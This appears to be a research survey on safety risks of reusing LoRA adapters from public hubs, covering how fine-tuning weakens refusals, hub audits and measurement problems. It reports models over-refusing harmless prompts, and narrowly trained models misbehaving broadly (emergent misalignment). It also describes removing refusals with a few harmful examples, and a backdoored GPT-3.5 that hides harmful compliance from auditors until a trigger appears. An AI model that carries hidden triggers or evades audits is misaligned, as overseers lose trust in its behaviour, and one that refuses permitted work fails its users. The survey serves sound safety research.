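# Safety risks of reusing fine-tunes from open, community-maintained adapter databases

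## What adapters are and how sharing them could cause harm

An adapter is a small file of numerical changes that someone can add to a large language model to alter its behaviour. People make adapters to specialise a general model, for example in answering medical questions, and many publish them on hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai where anyone can upload a model for others to download. Hugging Face alone hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. People who download an adapter usually get a short description with it, but not the data used to train it. Whether sharing adapters makes language models less safe depends first on what the adapters change.

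### Pre-trained checkpoints and safety-tuned models

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, most of them arranged in large tables, or matrices. Developers set these weights in stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The result, called a pre-trained checkpoint, is fluent but has little or no tendency to refuse anything. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The training in refusals is called safety tuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) describes this later stage as the only point in production training at which developers explicitly add safety.

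Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with the response the trainer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Safety tuning is one kind of fine-tuning. Teaching a model contract law is another, but its objective only rewards good answers about contracts and includes no term for preserving refusals. Fine-tuning has to change the model, and in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) saw no reason to assume that the changes would leave its safety training intact.

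An adapter's base model is the model its maker trained it to modify. This may be a safety-tuned model or a pre-trained checkpoint, though many researchers use "base model" only for the checkpoint. The difference matters when interpreting results. An adapter can remove a safety-tuned model's refusals, but a pre-trained checkpoint hasn't been trained to refuse, so the finished model will refuse harmful requests only if the adapter's maker taught it to.

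### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning rewrites every weight and produces a new model as large as the old one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to them. It is now the commonest kind of adapter. For one weight matrix the formula is

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns, and W' is the adapted matrix. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it entry by entry. The maker chooses the rank r, a small whole number, and the constant α. The ratio α/r sets the strength of the correction. Only A and B change during training. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* that A usually starts with random values and B with zeros,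 so BA is zero and the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original. At that rank, the correction can combine only eight underlying patterns of change. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs few such patterns, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank of 12,288. Although B and A are small, their product BA has as many entries as W and can change every weight in it.

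With GPT-3's 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, with corrections to only two kinds of matrix, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Swapping adapters also takes little work, since subtracting one BA restores W, and another can then be added. Adapters for smaller models are small enough to share over an ordinary home connection. In the *PEFT documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for a software library that makes adapters, an example adapter for a 350-million-weight model consists of a settings file and a 6.3-megabyte weights file. An example from Thinking Machines, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, is about 146 megabytes.

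### What a file check can and cannot establish

An adapter is a set of differences from the model its maker started from, so it is meaningful only relative to that model. The settings file names the model, and the loading software reads this name, fetches the base model and adds the adapter to it, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. But the name can be wrong. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) reports that some user-contributed adapters for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct had matrices that did not fit the model they were supposedly for. That kind of mismatch can be noticed, but confusing a pre-trained checkpoint with the safety-tuned model built from it would generally go unnoticed, because the two have matrices of the same size and the adapter loads on either.

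Safety tuning does not seem to occupy a separate part of a model's weights that an adapter could avoid changing. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models. They found the directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights most, then tested whether those directions were specific to safety. Updates along them strengthened useful and harmful learning alike. They also fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then removed the part of the resulting weight changes that lay along the same directions. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. The tests covered only simple, linear separations, so a more complicated one may exist, but a plain list of "safety weights" to guard looks unlikely.

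An ordinary file check therefore does not show how an adapter will affect a model's behaviour. It can confirm that the file opens, contains no executable code and holds matrices of the right shape. Liu and colleagues checked more carefully. They kept adapters that had licence information and used a format that stores only numbers, then removed those with mismatched shapes or with abnormally large or undefined values, which left 958. These checks were sensible for studying task performance, but they do not test whether a model with one of those adapters attached will refuse a harmful request. Two adapters can have the same format, size and stated base and differ only in the values inside A and B. A publisher may describe the behaviour on the model card, the page of information that accompanies an upload, but Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* notes that the software does not need the card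 to load the adapter.

### Accident, open removal and concealment

Harm can come about in three quite different ways, and evidence about one often says little about the others.

Accidental weakening happens when someone fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose and, as a side effect, the model refuses fewer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high-school students, whose maker trusts the original model's safety training and takes no further precautions. If the fine-tuning has damaged that training, the pupils receive harmful content and the maker may face legal consequences. Neither the publisher nor the person who downloads such an adapter knows that anything is wrong. Organisations are at risk as well as individuals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats public fine-tunes as a supply-chain risk for firms that deploy them without repeating the original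 safety training.

An adapter can also be unsafe because its maker never added safety examples, even if fine-tuning removed no existing safeguards. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for professional fields such as medicine and law on seven pre-trained checkpoints. With these adapters attached, the models complied with 69.8% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 1.4% when the training data also included safety examples. The checkpoints had no refusals for the adapters to remove, so the difference reflects the missing safety examples and doesn't measure how much fine-tuning damages a safety-tuned model. Downloaders face a similar problem in both cases, because the resulting expert refuses little and, as Arazzi and colleagues stress, nothing warns them of this.

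Some publishers deliberately remove a model's refusals and advertise the result as uncensored, sometimes with the label "abliterated". People who download such a model know this and want it. The harm falls mostly on others, such as someone whom a user defrauds or harasses with the model's help, or the customers of a business that builds on the model without telling them. Not everyone who wants fewer refusals wants to do harm, since safety-tuned models sometimes refuse ordinary questions. Disclosure has some value even when the weights don't change. After Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (*XSTest*, 2023) told the French company Mistral AI that one of its models complied with unsafe requests, the company added a note describing the model as intentionally unmoderated and offered a moderated alternative.

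Hidden behaviour is behaviour that an adapter's publisher knows about and the downloader does not. The adapter does its advertised job but also carries a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose. This harms the downloader and anyone who relies on the downloader's system. In 2023, Qi and colleagues expected backdoors to be a practical problem for safety audits. An auditor who never meets the condition sees a well-behaved model.

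It can be hard to tell from outside whether a publisher was careless or acted on purpose. Arazzi and colleagues include both cases in their threat model, which assumes a publisher who left refusals out "carelessly or deliberately". They do not claim to stop a publisher who designs an adapter to defeat their repair method, and a method that works well on accidents may do nothing against such a publisher.

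### How an adapter reaches its user

In the simplest case, a person picks one adapter, reads whatever the publisher wrote about it, and attaches the adapter to the base model. A label such as "uncensored" is an effective warning here if the person reads it.

Merging is less transparent. A person adds the weight changes from several adapters into one model, multiplying each by a coefficient that sets its share. The coefficients may all be equal, or software may tune them on a few dozen examples of the target task. Liu and colleagues point out that people who reuse public adapters have only the adapters, not the training data. The methods Liu and colleagues compare choose adapters at random, by similarity or by score on the target task, and none uses refusal behaviour as a criterion. An openly uncensored adapter can be included, and the merged model will carry no warning unless the person who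 made it writes one.

On the last route, nobody chooses adapters by hand. Software called a retriever picks them from a pool, the set available to it, to suit each request. Zhao, Gan and colleagues, in *LoraRetriever*, designed one for pools whose contents keep changing. According to *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), that system can use the best match alone, mix the outputs of several adapters, or fuse their weights. The user may see only the answer. In open removal, the publisher labels the adapter honestly, but if the retriever selects it and the system doesn't display the label, the user knows no more about it than about a backdoor.

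### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers mostly measure these effects by counting a model's responses to test prompts. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with, so lower is safer. Over-refusal is the opposite error, and testers report it as the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The model complies with 3 of the harmful requests and refuses 8 of the harmless ones, so its attack success rate is 3% and its over-refusal rate is 8%. The tester then attaches an adapter and repeats the test. The model now complies with 40 harmful requests and refuses 1 harmless one, so the rates are 40% and 1%. A user who asks only harmless questions would think the adapter had improved the model, because they would see only the drop in refusals.

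A model's attack success rate and its over-refusal rate are each misleading without the other. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Röttger and colleagues built the XSTest suite around this problem, with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. An early Llama 2 model refused to say where to buy a can of coke because it interpreted the question as being about illegal drugs. Frequent refusal also doesn't guarantee safety. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly downloadable models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%. Airavata, an Indian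 model, did badly on both measures, with 40.70% and 11.70%.

Attack success rates also depend on which judge scores the answers. Some automated judges count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, while others assess whether the text could plausibly cause harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on identical outputs from two Llama models and got rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. One commercial filter marked dozens of refusals as harmful, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Adapter studies have the same problem, with wider gaps between judges. Arazzi and colleagues scored their Llama-3.1-8B adapters with three judges and got attack success rates of 61%, 67% and 90%, the highest from the keyword check.

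*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two such rates can be compared only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge validly measures it. A rate from one attempt per prompt is not comparable to a rate that counts the best of many attempts. For adapters, a before-and-after comparison with the same prompts and judge is much better evidence than two percentages from different papers.

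Even a sound comparison covers only the prompts on the tester's list, which are often single questions in English. It also measures compliance, which is not the same as damage, since an answer can comply and still be wrong. Wan and colleagues found that a human annotator could not always tell whether a claim outside their own knowledge was true. The limited list of prompts matters most for backdoors, because a backdoored adapter can score as well as a clean one if no prompt meets the condition its maker set to trigger it.

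## What controlled experiments show about fine-tuning and refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran experiments that set the pattern for later work. They fine-tuned two safety-tuned models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on several sets of examples and compared each model's answers before and after. Their test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The study's attack success rates count only answers that scored 5, which is a fairly strict standard.

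### Harmful, backdoored and harmless training data

Some of the training sets were openly harmful. Training on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama 2. With 50 examples, Llama 2 reached 80.3%. Training on 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5's score on a general conversation test only slightly, from 8.00 to 7.46 out of 10, so the damage would probably be hard to notice in ordinary use. These results suggest that a publisher can deliberately remove a model's refusals with very little data.

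The same researchers built a backdoored GPT-3.5. It complied with 4.2% of the test prompts in their plain form, close to the original model's 1.8%, but with 63.3% when the prompts met the hidden condition.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Alpaca is a collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model, and Dolly is a smaller collection written by Databricks employees. One pass over Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly raised them to 23.9% and 12.1%. Qi and colleagues had first removed examples that touched on safety, including 1,902 from Alpaca, to imitate a developer who takes no safety precautions. The size of the effect depended on the test. The Alpaca-trained Llama 2 scored 5.2% on another set of harmful prompts, with a judge that only checked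 for refusal phrases.

Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals in most later experiments on downloadable models, but the size of the effect varied widely. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on three narrower tasks. Its rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after school mathematics. Google's Gemma 1.1 started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9% on the same tasks. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger increases after full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples. The rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

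Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues later reported a contrary result in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). After they used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, the model complied with fewer harmful prompts than before. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. The 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 may therefore no longer describe fine-tuning on a company's own servers. When people train adapters for a downloaded model, no such company supervises the process.

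### How much a safety score moves by chance

Most of these figures come from one or a few training runs. Fraser and colleagues studied what happens when someone repeats the experiment. They trained LoRA adapters for two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, saving a copy after each of five passes over the data. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. Together with some extra runs on altered data, this produced 150 saved models, which they tested on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

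In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes complied with either 73% or 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests, depending only on the seed. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning. More randomness made the Llama models look less safe on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

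The jump from 6% to 75% in the main finding is far too big to be explained by the seed, but this variation does make smaller differences unreliable. For example, a nine-point gap between single runs can't settle whether longer training does less harm. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's rate fell from 31.8% after one pass over Alpaca to 23.0% after five, but the models that Fraser and colleagues trained on Alpaca and Dolly either got worse with further passes or stayed at the same raised level. Nine points is a rough guide rather than a margin of error, because other models may vary more or less than these two.

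Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the versions without "Instruct" in the name, which are pre-trained checkpoints. If they used those versions, some of the rise in compliance, the study's main trend, would come from the models learning to answer instructions at all rather than from losing refusals. The finding about random variation holds either way.

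The judge also gave the same label to very different answers. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one Llama model produced a mild remark about the economy and a Mistral model produced a list of abuse, and the judge counted both as compliance.

### Domain adapters that never learned to refuse

Arazzi and colleagues measured the difference between adapters trained with and without safety data, not the damage done by fine-tuning. They trained ten adapters in each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, and a second version of each on the same material plus examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety-training dataset. They did this for models with between 7 and 72 billion weights, and tested two held-back adapters per field. Attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time against the domain adapters and 1.4% of the time against the versions with safety data.

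The 69.8% is the average of three judges' figures, 55%, 67% and 87%. These vary widely, but even the lowest is far above 1.4%. The twins did not do equally well in every case. For Qwen2.5-7B, one judge put the safer adapters at 19%, while the other two put them at about 1%.

All seven models were pre-trained checkpoints, which comply freely even with no adapter attached. Qi, Panda and colleagues, using other prompts and another judge, measured 68.6% for the pre-trained version of Llama 2 7B and 85.4% for that of Gemma 7B. The 69.8% is therefore about what one would expect if the adapters had no effect on safety. The comparison does show that a model doesn't pick up refusals while learning medicine or law, and that a maker can add them with little loss of accuracy. The twins lost an average of 2.8 percentage points on factual questions in their field.

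Arazzi and colleagues also report that an instruction-tuned model with domain adapters complied with 54.1% of harmful prompts. The adapters probably weakened its refusals, since instruction-tuned models usually comply with far fewer. But the comparison doesn't include the same model without an adapter, so it can't show how much compliance rose.

Adding safety data helped less when Qi and colleagues tried it on a model that had already been safety-tuned. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 safety examples mixed into Alpaca, the rate after fine-tuning was 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still about four times the original rate.

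### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them is of uneven quality.

**The opening words.** Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety tuning changes mainly the first few words of a reply. Refusals are formulaic: on harmful test prompts, Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is a product of two factors:

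P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Safety tuning can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to nearly zero just by making the model unlikely to start one, while teaching it little about stopping once it has started. Later training then needs to change only the opening words to undo the protection.

To check this, the researchers compared safety-tuned models with their pre-trained checkpoints on a set of harmful answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as the predictions differ. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. They also made the pre-trained Llama 2 begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The attack success rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, although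 this model had received no safety tuning.

The best evidence that preserving a response's opening words preserves most refusals comes from an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty was strong for the first five tokens and weak afterwards. After training on conversation summaries, the attack success rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% under ordinary fine-tuning, and the model's summaries were nearly as good as those from ordinary fine-tuning.

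The results for Gemma 1.1 show that this account is at least incomplete. Its refusals were just as formulaic and its safety tuning just as concentrated in the opening tokens, yet fine-tuning on the harmless tasks barely affected it. Harmful examples easily broke its refusals, taking it to 81.6%. Shallow safety tuning may make a model fragile without determining whether a given harmless dataset will weaken its refusals.

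Safety tuning can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that introduces the training in stages. The staged method suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of harmful answers 2.7 times as strongly on average. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra training in returning to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. Harmless fine-tuning then did less damage to the model's safety training, though harmful fine-tuning could still break it.

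*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that refusals are more fragile when the later training data resembles the data used for safety tuning. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers safety-tuned their own versions of Llama 2. They trained some versions on the safety examples most similar to the Alpaca dataset, and others on the least similar or on a random selection. They then fine-tuned all of them on Alpaca.

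With 5,000 safety examples, the harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 44.67% for the most similar data and 39.67% for the least similar, a five-point difference that could easily come from the random seed. The paper's headline difference of 10.33 points matches a run that also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. With only 1,000 safety examples, the random selection did worst, at 56.33% against 48.33% for the most similar data, contrary to the theory. The amount of safety data had a clearer effect. The score was 32.33% for a model trained on all 7,774 safety examples and 55.33% for one trained on none. Similarity may matter a little, but these results only weakly support it as the main cause.

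**Conflicting examples.** Another theory is that the damage comes from particular harmless examples that happen to push the model's weights against its safety tuning. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least. Its attack success rate still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Selecting examples with a different measure of conflict gave 66.7%. Conflict seems to make the damage worse, but most of the damage remains without it.

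Guo and colleagues propose instead that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that the last stages of its computation no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. They call this a routing failure.

Part of their evidence is a measure of how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each harmful prompt i, they calculated the gradient gᵢ, which records how the log-probability of a refusal would respond to a tiny change in each weight of one matrix. They combined the N prompts into a table called the empirical Fisher matrix:

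F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it rose 11.2-fold for a matrix in the model's last layer. For answering science questions, a skill used as a comparison, it rose only 1.2-fold.

The increase in the gradient could be a result of weaker refusal rather than its cause. The gradient is small while the model is almost certain to refuse, and it tends to grow once refusal becomes less likely for any reason. In a second test, the researchers copied the internal state of the last layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the reply begins, and this restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is also weak evidence, because the last layer's state feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word, so copying it would restore most of the preference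 under nearly any theory.

The ease of restoring refusals is more persuasive evidence. Guo and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 with extra safety tuning, whose rate of harmful replies had risen to 59.6% after fine-tuning, and made its replies begin with a refusal phrase. The rate fell to 2.1% with no change to the weights. In a version with less extra safety tuning, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. The pre-trained Llama 2 responded to a refusal phrase in much the same way, so this doesn't prove that safety tuning survives fine-tuning intact, but it is consistent with the account based on opening words. In both accounts, harmless training changes whether the model begins its reply by refusing and leaves most of its other knowledge in place.

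Whether a fine-tuned model refuses seems to depend on how novel the training data is to it. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with Llama-3.2-1B's own. Training the model on its own answers did much less harm than training it on the originals, and one pass over the rewritten Dolly made it slightly safer. The mechanics of fine-tuning were the same in both cases, so they alone can't explain the harm.

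### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

In direct comparisons, LoRA does not do less damage than full fine-tuning, so its use is no reason to be less concerned about adapters. The table below shows attack success rates after training on Alpaca. The Llama 2 figures come from Qi and colleagues, and the rest come from Guo and colleagues.

| Model | Training examples | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
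|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | about 50,000 | 0.3% | 16.1% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 | 6.2% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 | 7.3% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

LoRA looks worse in the Llama 2 row, but Qi and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method, which gave LoRA a higher learning rate (bigger steps at each update) and a smaller batch size (fewer examples behind each step). When they gave full fine-tuning LoRA's batch size, its rate rose to 23.6%, which nearly closes the gap.

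Guo and colleagues found LoRA much safer, especially with 100 examples. Their settings differed between the methods too, and they averaged results over only two seeds. A LoRA correction starts at zero, and 100 examples allowed only about 20 updates, so the adapters may not have changed enough to do much harm. With 5,000 examples, Llama 3.1 with LoRA complied with 44.8% of harmful prompts.

After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Any maker who tried the model would notice that something had gone wrong. With LoRA, the model still scored 65.3%. The LoRA result may be worse for people who download adapters, because they would have no reason to be suspicious of a model that works well but refuses much less.

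LoRA can also change refusals thoroughly when that is the aim. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used it to add refusals to models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The resulting models were about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones and kept more of their reasoning ability. In experiments cited by Fraser and colleagues, Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024) used LoRA and harmful data to reduce models' refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%. LoRA therefore offers very little protection against a publisher who wants to remove refusals, even if it offers some protection against accidental changes.

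Learning rate and batch size also have a large effect. In the 2023 experiments, full fine-tuning of Llama 2 on Alpaca produced a harmfulness rate of 16.1% at the officially recommended settings. Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 raised it to 34.2%, and also cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised it to 46.4%. A hobbyist who departs from the recommended settings could nearly triple the harmfulness rate with the same training data.

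The effect of rank is harder to assess because Guo and colleagues and Arazzi and colleagues both kept it at 32. Their results can't show whether adapters of lower rank are safer. Such adapters may not be, since Guo and colleagues found that sensitivity to safety was concentrated in a few directions, which an adapter of very low rank could still affect.

The effect of more data varies by model. Going from 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples raised Llama 3.1's rate under LoRA nearly twentyfold but only doubled Qwen2.5's. Llama 2's different results after fine-tuning on conversation summaries and on school mathematics suggest that the subject of the data matters too.

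### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave outside that task. Betley and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Fraser and colleagues, trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved when asked questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. One possible explanation, from Giordani (2025) as cited by Guo and colleagues, is that narrow training disturbs internal features that the model also relies on for safety.

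This matters for adapters because most are narrow by design. It also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of harm. The training data is flawed, unlike a set of harmless summaries, but the maker may intend only the narrow behaviour and not know about the rest. A test made up of harmful requests could miss the problem because it checks whether a model refuses them, not whether it gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

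Adapters with narrow, harmful training do circulate. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded one from Hugging Face that its publisher had made to give risky financial advice. When they attached it to a pre-trained checkpoint, the model gave harmful answers to 63% of misuse prompts. It is unclear how much of that rate came from a broad effect of the financial training and how much from the checkpoint's own lack of refusals.

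### From laboratory adapters to shared ones

These experiments cannot show how common the damage is among adapters that people share. The researchers chose the training data and relied heavily on Alpaca and Dolly, which train a model to answer whatever it is asked. Many public adapters have other purposes, such as imitating a fictional character or correcting scanned text. Qi and colleagues also removed the safety-related examples from both datasets, and Fraser and colleagues used the same filtered versions. Training on the ordinary public copy of Alpaca, which includes those examples, may do less damage.

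The choice of models also limits the results. The experiments on accidental damage used models from 2023 and 2024, and the downloadable models that researchers tested before and after fine-tuning had at most about 13 billion weights. Larger or newer models could be easier or harder to damage.

An attack success rate measures how one model responds to many prompts, so even a perfectly representative experiment wouldn't show what share of adapters are unsafe. An average of 69.8% doesn't mean that seven in ten are. Estimating that share requires sampling adapters from the hubs and testing each one on the base model its maker intended, with and without the adapter.

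## What surveys and audits of public hubs find

Researchers have counted the adapters on public hubs, inspected their files and scored small selections of published fine-tunes. None of these studies tested refusals in a random sample of adapters, so the share of public adapters that weaken refusals is still unknown. The studies give a fair idea of what people find when they search a hub and how widely published fine-tunes differ in safety.

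### The size of the hubs

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. A repository usually holds the files of one model or adapter. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, reported a little over 2.9 million in July, so the hub grew by roughly a tenth in about four months.

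Figures for LoRA adapters are less exact. Liu and colleagues put the number on Hugging Face at "hundreds of thousands" in February 2026. *Safety Direction Adapter* reports that on 7 January 2026, Hugging Face listed 617 adapters and 845 other fine-tunes of one small model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

Civitai, where users mainly share tools for generating images, consists almost entirely of adapters. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items published there between November 2022 and January 2025. About 218,000 of them (94.04%) were adapters, and only 4.28% were complete models. The count is nearly two years old, so the total is probably higher now.

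The number of uploads is a poor guide to how many people an unsafe adapter would reach, because use is concentrated on a few adapters. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated* (2026) cites figures from a commercial image-generation service where people used 874 adapters over 24 days. The most popular 5%, about 44 adapters, received 53.5% of all uses. If people use language-model adapters in a similar way, the safety of a few dozen popular adapters matters more than the average safety of all adapters on a hub.

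### Adapters for a different base model

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, ran two basic checks on public LoRAs for language models. The first compared the base model named in an adapter's settings file with the exact model the researchers wanted to use. The second measured the total size of the adapter's weight changes:

size = √( Σ (s·BA)ᵢⱼ² )

The sum covers every entry of every matrix that the adapter corrects, and s is the strength of the correction, usually α/r. An adapter needed a size above 1.0 to pass. The four adapters in the main experiments had sizes between 1.07 and 16.62. Another adapter, published as a coding specialist, had a size of 0.02 and barely changed the model's behaviour.

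To estimate how common such failures are, one study searched Hugging Face for LoRAs for two models, removed duplicates and randomly selected 40 for each model.

| Model searched for | Loaded | Named another base | Almost no weight change | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35 of 40 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 27 of 40 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 62 of 80 | 41 | 11 | 6 |

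Only 6 of the 80 adapters (7.5%) passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 (66%) had a base mismatch and 11 changed almost nothing. Another four loaded but failed for reasons that Aharon and colleagues do not explain. The weight changes in those four may have been small but not close to zero.

The 66% figure counts adapters whose settings file named a base model other than the exact one the researchers were looking for, so it does not mean that two-thirds of adapters have false labels. A search for "mistral 7b" mostly finds adapters for versions 0.1 and 0.2, which all failed the check for version 0.3 although they may work perfectly well on the versions their makers intended. The paper's introduction describes the 7.5% as adapters that pass "for their declared base", but according to its appendix the researchers compared each adapter with their chosen model. They also describe the check as an exact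 comparison of names. If they applied it literally, an adapter that named another copy of the same model would have failed too.

The result is best read as the chance of getting a usable adapter by searching for a model's name and taking what comes up. The sample followed Hugging Face's search ranking, as an ordinary user would, so it is less suited to describing the hub as a whole. Searches for three other models, from Meta and Alibaba, gave similar results, and between three and five of every 40 adapters passed.

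Neither check tests safety, and Aharon and colleagues note that an adapter could pass both and still contain a backdoor. A wrong base model still matters for safety, because any testing the maker did was on a different model, so nobody knows how the new combination responds to harmful requests.

### How one adapter distorted a merge

Aharon and colleagues came across a labelling error on Hugging Face while choosing adapters by hand. A page described one adapter as compatible with Llama 3.1, but the adapter's settings file listed the older Llama 3. The adapter still loaded on Llama 3.1 without an error.

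The researchers measured the effect on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 70.7% of them on its own. Adding four adapters that had passed both checks, at full strength, reduced this to 61.5%. Adding the mislabelled adapter as a fifth reduced it to 38.1%, a loss of 23.4 points. (The paper's text gives 22.2 points, the difference from an earlier run of the four-adapter merge that scored 60.3%.) By contrast, adding the nearly empty coding adapter changed the score by only 0.3 points.

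The researchers' original set of four adapters included both of these faulty ones. Merging that set seemed to cause a loss of 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for the four sound adapters. Anyone using the original set to study merging would have blamed the method for damage that came mostly from one file.

It is less certain that the wrong base caused the damage. The mislabelled adapter's weight changes had a total size of about 46, nearly three times that of the largest sound adapter. Aharon and colleagues did not report testing the adapter on Llama 3, where it might have harmed mathematics as well. Their experiment shows that one adapter can spoil a merge, but not whether the cause was the mismatch or the size of the weight changes.

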